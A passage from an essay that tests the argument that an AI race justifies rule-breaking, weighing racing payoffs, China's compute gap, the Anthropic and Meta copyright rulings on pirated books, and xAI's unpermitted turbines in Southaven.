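| The country holds back | 0 | 120 |
| The country races | 30 | 100 |

If the rival races with probability *p*, the country's expected loss is 120*p* if it holds back and 30 + 70*p* if it races. These are equal when *p* is 0.6, so the country should race only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will.

That calculation treats the rival's choice as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country that races makes its rival much more likely to race. If the rival would be 90 per cent likely to race when the country races, racing carries an expected loss of 93 units. Racing is then the better choice only if the rival would be more than 77.5 per cent likely to race even when the country holds back.

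Whether to race or hold back also depends on how bad loss of control would be. If it were more than five times as bad as defeat, holding back would be better even against a rival that was certain to race. Someone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction may well judge it to be that bad.

The example leaves out the gains from winning. If victory were worth more than about 33 units in itself, the country would do better to race regardless of what its rival did. But an argument from necessity has to rest on preventing harm, and most of the gain from dominating other countries would come at their expense. A defeat also doesn't count in full, because the moral case depends on how much worse one side's victory would be than the other's.

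In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will, so inspections to check compliance would not have to be perfect.

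A self-interested state would build superintelligence if it thought that building it carried a 10 per cent risk of losing control, that refraining carried a 20 per cent chance of China building it, and that Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction. If China would run the same 10 per cent risk of losing control, the state would do better to refrain once it considers loss of control more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The physicist Arthur Compton took the extreme view when he considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

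*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates such thresholds for two states that may differ in strength. It assumes that a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the states are equally strong, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, each state will pause when the other does, provided a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Once that ratio reaches about 8.9, each state will pause even if its rival races. For a state with an 88 per cent chance of winning when both race, this second threshold falls to about 1.4.

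In this model, a state has less reason to race the further ahead it is. The model is crude: it has only one round and no option to continue more carefully. Critics might add that two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and that Leonard Dung also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the triple-risk paper. But anyone who defends racing still has to account for the same trade-off, which slogans about winning don't do.

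### How close China is

China is a long way behind the United States in computing hardware. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. American export controls restrict what Huawei can buy and make. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. According to Epoch AI, the research group that published both estimates, smuggling would not close the gap, because even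 with ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Other measures make China look stronger. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. But gigawatts measure electricity, and Huawei's chips do less computing with the same amount of it. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China's huge expansion of its power supply could help narrow the gap.

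The models themselves are much closer. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of the global model race and point to GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. That will alarm someone who believes a few months could be decisive. But following closely is easier than overtaking. A company can train its models on a competitor's outputs, as some American developers have accused others of doing, and a follower that depends on this method can't use it to get there first.

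Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Some Chinese companies do have that ambition. In 2025, the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The evidence supports a fear of strong Chinese competition, and perhaps of a later race, better than it supports the claim that China is about to win a race now.

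### Whether the race began as a story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither public rhetoric nor public evidence about investment supported the claim that China was racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. In a passage quoted in the triple-risk paper, he concluded that the narrative was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believed it, while others may have been exaggerating. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in light regulation.

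An interested party can still be right. Public evidence might also miss a secret programme, although the largest data centres are hard to hide. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thought it plausible that a leader could at some point make its advantage permanent. His findings matter most for the burden of proof. When a company that stands to gain from an emergency is also the main source of evidence for it, others have good reason to ask for independent confirmation.

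A race can also become real because people believe in it. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's essays help bring about the dangerous world they describe by presenting AI as a matter of national survival that calls for extraordinary measures. Chinese officials can read American calls for military superiority too, and may respond by racing. People who favor racing might answer that the stakes are too high to wait for proof that China is racing, because by then it would be too late to respond. This is a fair reason to prepare early, but preparation seldom requires breaking a rule.

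### Spending more and breaking rules

A government can reasonably spend a great deal on guarding against a danger it thinks unlikely, as it does on defence. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that China will gain a decisive advantage, it may pay for research, power stations and better security at AI companies. Voters can object, and later governments can change course. But breaking a rule harms the people it was protecting, who had no say in the decision, so the possibility of defeat is too weak a reason to break one.

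The rule-breaker also has to defend a particular act, and one act rarely changes the outcome of a race between countries. In the earlier example where both countries race, a company might break a rule and raise its country's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent in the cases where nobody loses control. Those cases make up 80 per cent of the total, so the act averts 0.8 × 0.02 × 100, or 1.6 units of harm. If the rule was a safety precaution, and breaking it raises the risk of losing control by more than about 0.6 of a percentage point, the act does more harm than good.

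Even two points is a generous estimate of the effect of one company's shortcut. American developers compete mainly with one another, and a company that gets ahead by skipping a test or copying an archive may only be taking the lead from another American company. That makes a Chinese victory less likely only if the United States as a whole moves faster.

Governments also have lawful ways to preserve a lead, such as restricting chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The United States has nevertheless loosened its controls on these chips. Companies can protect their model weights from theft. Aschenbrenner himself considered this essential, since a thief would gain the benefit of the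 American effort without having to be careful. And if Katzke and Futerman are right, the American and Chinese governments could agree to hold back and monitor each other's largest data centres, though nobody has yet shown that they would.

The race argument is therefore weakest when the rule being broken is a safety rule, because breaking it adds to one of the dangers that the race already creates. A developer that copies copyrighted books without permission doesn't obviously make its AI harder to control, so its argument depends more on whether it could have got the same data lawfully.

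## Training data and the claim that there was no lawful way

Two companies that copied millions of books from pirate sites have had to disclose in court how they did it and what else they tried. Those disclosures make training data a good case for testing the condition that no lawful alternative would avert the harm.

### What OpenAI called impossible

In 2023 a committee of the British House of Lords asked what options developers had for building language models without copyrighted data. OpenAI's *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) gave the best-known answer. It said that copyright covers almost everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code, so it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that a model trained only on public domain books and drawings more than a century old might be "an interesting experiment"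 but would not meet people's needs.

That is very likely true, but copyrighted material can be licensed. In the same answer, OpenAI listed licensed material as one of its three main sources of training data, along with publicly available text on the internet and material from its users and human trainers. It also mentioned a deal it had already made with the Associated Press. An argument from necessity based on this claim therefore needs the further premise that developers could not get permission for enough of the material.

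The claim that there was no lawful way depends on the number of copyright owners. A leading model learns from trillions of words, and even the writer of a blog post normally owns the copyright in it. Many of these owners are anonymous or dead. Suppose a developer would gain ten cents from a post, but finding its author and agreeing terms would take $20 of someone's time. No price would make the deal worthwhile, even if the author would accept a penny. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in court that bargaining would cost it more than it stood to gain, so it would either stop dealing with owners or stop developing the technology. President Trump made the point more bluntly in July 2025, saying that paying for every article and book an AI learns from was "not doable". He added that China was not paying, which would put American companies that paid at a disadvantage but would not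 make paying impossible.

The argument that there are too many works to license is also much stronger when each work has a different owner. According to Rijo, the publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. A developer could in principle license all of them with one contract per publisher, but could not sign separate contracts with 10.8 million bloggers.

### Reasonably necessary and strictly necessary

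Fair use is a separate defence from necessity and treats lawful alternatives differently. Necessity doesn't excuse a hiker who breaks into a cabin when she could rent a room next door, but a company whose copying is fair doesn't need a licence even if the owner is offering one. Judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases both refused to count lost licence fees as harm to the authors. If such fees counted, an owner could object to any fair use by arguing that the copier might have paid, and the defence would hardly ever succeed.

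Courts ask how much copying the purpose reasonably required. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors argued, among other things, that the company had not strictly needed their books. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic could have trained its models on other books, or on none, if it had spent more on staff writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones and electricity for extra training. But he still ruled that using the books for training was "reasonably necessary", because each model needed billions of words and using any one book was about as reasonable as using another.

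A plea of necessity would probably have failed on those facts, because the company had a lawful alternative and only had to pay for it.

### How Anthropic got its books

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. That month or the next, one of them, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. In June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from the site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup found that Mann and the company knew the copies were pirated. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought books from many places but preferred to avoid what Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

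The company later became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. That spring Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept going, since another technology company soon reached one with a major publisher. Instead, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

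On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled on what Anthropic had done with the books:

- Training on them was fair use. He compared the models to readers who learn to write, and stressed that the authors had not accused Claude of giving users copies of their work.
- Scanning the print books was fair use too, for the narrower reason that each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had bought.
- Building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic kept them even after deciding not to train on them, and Alsup saw no justification "except for Anthropic's pocketbook and convenience".

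The judge doubted that anyone could ever show that it was reasonably necessary to download a pirated copy of a book that was on sale, even if they trained a model on it at once and then deleted it. But he did not decide the case on that ground. He also did not rule on copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, and he left damages to a trial. Anthropic settled before that trial because, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How Kadrey seeks to become Bartz II* (2025), it faced enormous damages that its victory on training had not reduced.

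Alsup's reasoning about the pirated copies resembles the test for a lawful alternative. He contrasted Anthropic with copiers in two older cases who could not have bought or borrowed what they copied. One was a critic of a cult who quoted from a training manual shown only to trainees sworn to secrecy. The other illustrated a history book with drawings copied from photographs that were not for sale or loan. Anthropic could have bought the authors' books, and it later did.

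Anthropic was a few weeks old when it made its first download, and it may not have been able to spend many millions of dollars on printed books then. A lack of money is a weaker excuse for the two million copies it took eighteen months later. It also doesn't usually entitle a business to take what it needs. A new restaurant that can't afford an oven, for example, has to borrow the money or open later.

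Scanning books it had bought was plainly the safer choice for Anthropic, even though, as a defender might point out, nobody knew in 2021 whether courts would allow it. Anthropic needed courts to accept that its training was lawful however it got the books.

### Meta's abandoned licences

Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried harder to pay. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued it in *Kadrey v. Meta* for training its Llama models on their books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria set out the history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025).

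Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, and the company approached several major publishers. Some apparently ignored it, and only one proposed a price. The right to license books for AI training turned out to belong generally to individual authors rather than publishers, and no organisation licensed it on the authors' behalf. In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis to find out whether books improved its models, planning to buy licences if they did. In the spring of 2023, after the matter had gone up to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. It gave up negotiating once it had confirmed that these included most of the works it could have licensed from certain publishers.

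These failed negotiations show only that clearing the rights to books was difficult, though they are the best evidence that developers can't do it. All thirteen authors said they would have been open to a licence, but Meta never asked them. Meta could also have bought and scanned books, as Anthropic later did, instead of licensing or pirating them. The free copies also seem to have made Meta less willing to keep negotiating.

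Chhabria rejected as "nonsense" the argument that requiring payment would halt the technology. He pointed out that a company that loses on fair use can keep copying if it gets permission. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. He wrote that if books were as necessary as the companies said, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders for it". Switching to public domain books instead would suggest that they had not needed the copyrighted ones so badly. At worst, he thought, the companies might move somewhat more slowly or make somewhat less money.

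This argument has a gap, because a collection of texts can be worth billions of dollars even though no single text in it is worth the cost of a negotiation. Chhabria expected publishers to acquire the missing rights from authors and license books in bulk, especially if developers had no free option. That seems plausible for books, but licensing millions of small websites would probably take a new law, such as one creating a compulsory licence, which lets anyone copy a work in return for a fee set by the authorities. American law already has one for musicians who record other people's songs. Developers who think that clearing rights is impossible could ask Congress for something similar without breaking any rule.

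Meta still won the case. Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases, because the resulting models could flood the market with competing works, but the thirteen authors suing Meta had presented no meaningful evidence of such harm. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records the outcome as "Fair use found", although the ruling binds only those thirteen. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (March 2026), Chhabria repeated that the reason for Meta's win was not that such copying is actually fair.

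He also suggested in 2025 that copying for nonprofit purposes such as national security or medical research might be fair even if it did some damage to the market. This brings fair use closer to necessity, because the purpose of the copying would be to protect people from harm. A company that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars could hardly rely on that argument.

The two judges disagreed about piracy. Alsup required a separate justification for each use of a copy, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was to train models. Alsup's method suits an argument from necessity better, because a good purpose doesn't show that every step towards it was needed. Chhabria gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a pirate library to write about pirate libraries. He thought that would almost certainly be fair use, but acknowledged that the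 researcher would have fewer other ways to get the books than Meta did.

### Uploading as a side effect

Meta downloaded the pirate libraries with BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another and, by default, upload pieces to others. The authors therefore accuse it of distributing their books as well as copying them. In February 2026 Meta answered that any uploading was also fair use. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that the company called uploading "an inherent characteristic of the BitTorrent protocol". Meta said that BitTorrent was more efficient and reliable than the alternatives, and that for one library, Anna's Archive, it was the only way to get the books in bulk.

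On this account, uploading was necessary only because Meta had already chosen to get all of Anna's Archive, which required using BitTorrent. If it had bought its books instead, it would not have uploaded anything.

Meta may have been able to use BitTorrent without uploading anything. One of its engineers wrote a script to stop the company's machines from sharing files once they had downloaded them, though it apparently did not prevent sharing during the download. According to testimony Chhabria cited, users could change the default settings so that downloading did not always involve uploading.

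Publishers in three related cases wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose how they had downloaded similar collections. Meta's claim would be hard to sustain if either company had switched uploading off. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused the request, saying that the publishers' expert could test the software. On 11 September 2026, he ordered Meta to hand over records of the commands its staff had typed on the servers used for the downloading. Van der Sar described the dispute as still open that month. By then, the authors had added a claim that Meta's uploading helped other people to infringe.

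### Unsettled law

Judges disagree about whether developers need permission. Earlier in 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool that competed with one from Thomson Reuters. The case went to appeal. Bibas emphasised that the tool did not generate text, so his ruling may not extend to chatbots. The authors who lost to Meta asked Chhabria to let them appeal, citing differing rulings on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

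The judge in OpenAI's case may divide the question further. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked him for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. It argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work as of 5 November 2026. Copyright owners filed eight more AI lawsuits that month, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

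A developer that trains on unlicensed text in the meantime is taking a legal risk, which is different from facing an emergency. If it loses, it can't show that the training was necessary by pointing out that the law was unclear, though the uncertainty may make it less blameworthy.

### What lawful data costs

Developers have already licensed a good deal of text. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The Times is therefore willing to sell licences, although it is suing OpenAI. HarperCollins agreed in 2024 to license some nonfiction books to a technology company for three years at a reported $5,000 per title, split equally with the authors.

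At that price, a licence for every title in a collection the size of Books3 would cost about $980 million. Meta's $100 million would have covered 20,000 books, and seven million books would cost $35 billion. Meta expected between $2 billion and $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025. A start-up facing these sums would understandably look for a cheaper way. The real cost would probably be lower, since someone licensing a whole catalogue could expect a discount and few developers need every book. Other companies have begun trying to make deals easier, including the start-up Human Native AI, as James Smith, who runs it, told UK Parliament committees.

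A developer can also use text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. In June 2025 a team led by Nikhil Kandpal released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources. The team used it to train two models, each with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They trained one on a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as the first two Llama models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power.

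Llama 2 was already two years old by then. The Chinese company Alibaba had trained Qwen3, a newer model of similar size, on about 36 trillion tokens, and it did much better. The experiment therefore showed that developers could build a useful model lawfully, but not that they could build a leading one. It also doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI's statement to the Lords, because most openly licensed text is still under copyright.

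### Impossible, slower, dearer or worse

When developers say that they had no alternative, they may mean several different things.

| What the developer means | Example | When it supports a plea of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful route was impossible | Nobody can trace the author of an abandoned website | When averting the danger requires that particular text |
| It was slower | Negotiations with publishers would take two years | When the danger would arrive first |
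| It was dearer | Buying and scanning books costs many millions of dollars | Rarely, and only when the cost is out of all proportion to the owner's loss |
| The result would be worse | A model trained on open text makes more mistakes | When the weaker model could not avert the danger |

The law is strictest when the objection to a lawful alternative is its cost, which the International Court of Justice did not find decisive in the Danube case. In California, a lawful alternative defeats a necessity defense only if it is adequate. An alternative that is less convenient may well be adequate, unless it would come too late or be too weak to prevent the harm.

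Ethics is a little more permissive than the law. If the hiker could reach a public shelter in twenty minutes, she should walk there unless the walk would kill her, and if the shelter charges $100, she should pay. But it is harder to insist that a developer spend $20 to find the owner of a ten-cent text, because the owner wouldn't receive the $20 and would lose almost nothing from the copying. This is the best moral case for copying obscure web pages without asking. Even so, a developer could leave out sites whose owners object, as OpenAI says it lets them request, and set aside money for owners who come forward later. The same reasoning doesn't apply to books sold in shops, because at least part of the price of a new copy goes to the people who produced it.

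A slower or weaker lawful alternative also reduces the benefit that the rule-breaker can claim. In the earlier example, copying cut the chance of losing a race from 50 to 45 per cent. If licensed data would have cut it to 46 per cent, copying lowers it by only one more point, so only a hundredth of the harm of defeat can be weighed against the loss to authors. The benefit of breaking a rule should be measured against the best lawful alternative rather than against doing nothing. If that alternative leaves a probability *r* of some harm *H*, and breaking the rule leaves a probability *q*, the benefit is (*r* − *q*) × *H*.

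Anthropic's "slog" was a matter of time and money. The company bought millions of books in at most sixteen months, the time between Turvey's hiring and Alsup's ruling. To plead necessity for its earlier downloads, it would have to show that a grave danger would have arisen during a delay of about that length, and that having the books sooner would have helped avert it. Meta would have to explain why it could not have trained on other text while it negotiated. About two-thirds of the data for its first two Llama models already came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages.

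In its evidence to the Lords, OpenAI conceded that a developer could train a model on public domain works. Its argument was therefore mainly about quality, and a disappointing chatbot is not a grave harm. If the danger is a hostile state with better AI, the developer has to show that the text it copied helps produce abilities that would counter that danger. This might be possible for technical manuals or computer security research, but it is much harder for a novel such as Andrea Bartz's *The Herd*, of which Anthropic had downloaded five copies. Alsup found that the company valued such books for their good writing, because its customers wanted Claude to write well.

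Meta's witnesses explained that books also teach a model to keep track of long documents, and a defender could reply that intelligence analysts need this from a model as much as novelists do. But any long, coherent book would teach this, including the ones on sale.

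## Computing capacity built in haste, and the weighing of harms

A developer that hurries to build computing capacity can damage the health of people who are seldom its customers, whereas one that copies a book costs the writer, at worst, some income. The compute race is therefore a harder test of premise 4, which requires the act to do less harm than it averts.

The hurry is mostly about electricity. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that data centres use 4 to 5 per cent of American electricity and may use 9 to 17 per cent by 2030. Connecting a large site to the grid can take years. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, avoided the wait by bringing in gas turbines on trailers.

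### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and ran it partly on turbines that had no air permits. Aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed as many as 35 of them near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. That July the county health department issued a permit for 15.

By then xAI was planning to power a second data centre, Colossus 2, with turbines in Southaven, a suburb just across the state line in Mississippi. On 25 July 2025 one of its vice presidents told the state's environmental regulator about the plan. The regulator replied four days later that the turbines would count as "mobile sources", which need no permit, if they stayed on their trailers and left within 12 months. It also asked the company to limit pollution from the turbines. The first three arrived on 1 August.

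The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build any plant that could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. To get one, the owner must show by modelling that the plant won't push air pollution past federal limits, and must install the best available pollution controls. The public can comment before the regulator decides.

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a US civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) counts 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. It estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold, along with 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Actual emissions depend on how much the turbines run. On 31 October 2025, a thermal camera showed at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site operating.

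Nitrogen oxides help form ozone, which aggravates asthma, and the local air already exceeded the federal ozone standard. The NAACP described a nurse living less than a mile from the turbines who wears earplugs to sleep. It also described a couple five and a half miles away who invite relatives over less often, and one of them has been in hospital with breathing problems. These members describe noise, exposure and worry rather than an illness they can trace to the turbines. Air pollution raises the risk for many people, but it is usually hard to tell which of them it has harmed. Residents have also proposed a class action over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

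The company kept adding turbines. An inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* of 30 July 2026 lists 69, 32 of which arrived after the NAACP sued. Together, the turbines could generate about 1,775 megawatts. Only 14 had catalytic controls that could meet the limits for a permitted plant, while the other 55 used water injection, a weaker method. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports alleged emissions of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from the enlarged plant.

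In the order, the state and the company agreed that running the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's rules. The company promised to bring in no more turbines and to retire each one by a set date, the last in July 2027. The state let 13 stay beyond the original 12 months, three of them for a total of 17 months. In March 2026, after a process of about seven months, the company obtained a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines, but supply problems delayed part of the construction.

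On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown of the federal court in northern Mississippi disagreed with the state, holding that the turbines were not mobile sources, and refused to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its opinion but held that this did not bind the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), the ruling removed the company's main defence but did not decide whether xAI had violated the Clean Air Act.

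Hardiman (2026) found in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* that the company had removed 11 turbines by the end of August. If it keeps to the agreed schedule, 42 temporary turbines will still be there in January 2027. In late October Musk announced two more data centres in Southaven.

### What the company and the government argued

xAI's own legal defence is not necessity. It argued that it had relied on the regulator's letter, so in its view it had broken no rule. Someone who asks a regulator for permission and gets a written yes has a good excuse, even if the regulator was wrong. The excuse covers the first turbines better than the later ones, because the NAACP had warned the company in February 2026 that it considered them illegal. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP, adds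 that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had ruled that such turbines need permits before they run.

The argument from necessity came mostly from the federal government, which asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the case. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off power to AI that supports military operations. In passages quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the department said that a military version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had helped American forces use 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. xAI told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations",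 according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

In Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI*, Laura Thoms, a lawyer for the residents' side, called the government's motion "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies".

An army could suffer grave harm if it lost a tool it depended on during a war, so the government's argument deserves an answer. The government's evidence shows that the military uses Grok, but the government would also have to show that the military would lose Grok, or get a much worse service, if the unpermitted turbines stopped. The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until they had permits and proper controls, not to close the data centre. xAI also uses Colossus 2 to train new models, so it could presumably give military work priority over training if power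 ran short. The Pentagon's own count suggests that three other models could do some of the work.

Money explains the hurry at least as well. Cleanview, an energy data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 495 megawatts would earn about $5 billion to $6 billion a year. The maximum civil penalty for one continuing violation is $124,426 a day, or about $45 million a year, roughly what four megawatts would earn. Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the penalty would be about $1.2 billion a year. Losing the revenue would have been a missed benefit to the company, so it doesn't count as a harm that the turbines averted. But revenue on that scale does suggest that the company could have afforded catalytic controls on more than 14 of them.

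### Emergency powers

Governments have lawful ways to set ordinary rules aside. On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency and told federal agencies to use any lawful emergency powers they had to speed up energy projects. The Interior Department then announced that it would finish some environmental reviews in about 28 days instead of two years. Fifteen states sued, arguing that there was no emergency. In April 2025 Trump issued another order, on grid reliability, that named AI data centres as one cause of a surge in electricity demand.

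That second order told the energy secretary to make more use of section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The section lets the secretary order a power plant to run during a war, or when a shortage or sudden rise in demand creates an emergency. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the secretary, Chris Wright, used the section to keep it open, and he later renewed the order. The plant's owner reported a net cost of $29 million for roughly the first five weeks. Michigan's chief utility regulator said there was no emergency.

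Congress attached conditions to this power. If an order might conflict with an environmental law, the secretary must limit the plant's hours to what the emergency requires and keep the environmental damage as low as practicable. The order expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it. Officials can set compensation for the companies involved, and people affected by the order can challenge it in court. A plant is not liable for polluting more than the law allows if it does so because it is obeying the order.

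The Clean Air Act has an emergency clause. After a public hearing, a state's governor may ask the president to find that an energy emergency exists, and may then suspend some of the state's air pollution rules for up to four months. The governor can do this for a plant only if people nearby face high unemployment or a loss of energy for their homes and the suspension would help, so a shortage of electricity for training a chatbot doesn't qualify. This weakens any plea of necessity for running a plant without a permit because, as in the Oakland cannabis case, lawmakers have already decided which exceptions to allow.

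The Justice Department cited the energy emergency declaration in its motion, but the declaration does not itself exempt any plant from needing a permit. xAI relied instead on a regulator's reading of an ordinary exemption for mobile sources.

An owner who acts under a valid emergency order breaks no norm and needs no argument from necessity. The official who issued the order has to give reasons, does not keep the plant's revenue, and can attach conditions and an end date. When a company breaks a norm without such an order, it decides for itself whether there is an emergency and how long it lasts, though it profits from the breach, and the neighbours may learn of the decision only when they hear the turbines. Emergency powers still give the people harmed somewhere to object, but they can also be abused, as the Michigan case suggests, so it matters who may declare an emergency and who can overrule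 them.

### Weighing a single site

If an act lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by Δ*p*, compared with the best lawful alternative, the benefit to be weighed is Δ*p* × *H*. This equals *H* only if the harm is certain under that alternative and impossible with the act. Someone who defends an unpermitted power plant by saying that the country must not lose the AI race is counting all of *H* as the plant's benefit.

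An imaginary company could start a data centre seven months early by running a power plant without a permit. If losing the AI race would be as bad as a million deaths, and the extra pollution would cause ten, the plant looks easy to justify. That comparison uses the full value of winning, which the table replaces, step by step, with what this site contributes.

| What the calculation takes into account | Expected deaths averted |
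|---|---|
| The whole harm of losing the race | 1,000,000 |
| All the country's data centres together lower the chance of losing by 10 percentage points | 100,000 |
| The site provides 1 per cent of their capacity | 1,000 |
| Skipping the permit gains 7 months out of the site's 70 months of useful life | 100 |
| The company could lawfully have rented half of that capacity elsewhere | 50 |
| Nine-tenths of the remaining advantage is over other American companies | 5 |

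The plant would avert five expected deaths and cause ten, so the company should wait for its permit. These numbers are all invented and aren't estimates for Southaven. A defender could dispute any of them, most plausibly the share of the site's value assigned to the seven months, because a short period might decide a race. If those months carried half of the value instead of a tenth, the plant would avert 25 expected deaths and pass the test. The calculation also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, which a faster race may increase. But these disputes are all about facts concerning the site and its timing, and repeating how terrible defeat would be doesn't help settle them.

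Weighing data centres one at a time gives the same result as weighing them together if their effects simply add up. If a hundred identical companies skipped their permits, they would avert 500 expected deaths and cause 1,000, the same ratio as for one company. This method could wrongly reject a group of data centres only if many sites together would achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone, for instance because the country needs some minimum amount of computing power. In that case, no single company can justify its own breach without knowing what the others will do. But a government can consider all the sites at once, and change the permit rules for them if the case is good enough.

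### Harm to people who did not consent

Many people would reject the plant even if it averted 25 deaths and caused ten. A surgeon who killed one patient and used his organs to save five others would also avert more harm than he did, and almost everyone thinks that he would be a murderer. Deontologists are philosophers who hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. One simple way to reflect their view is to give extra weight to harm that people have not agreed to bear. If *C* is the harm the act causes, the actor may go ahead only if

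Δ*p* × *H* > *w* × *C*

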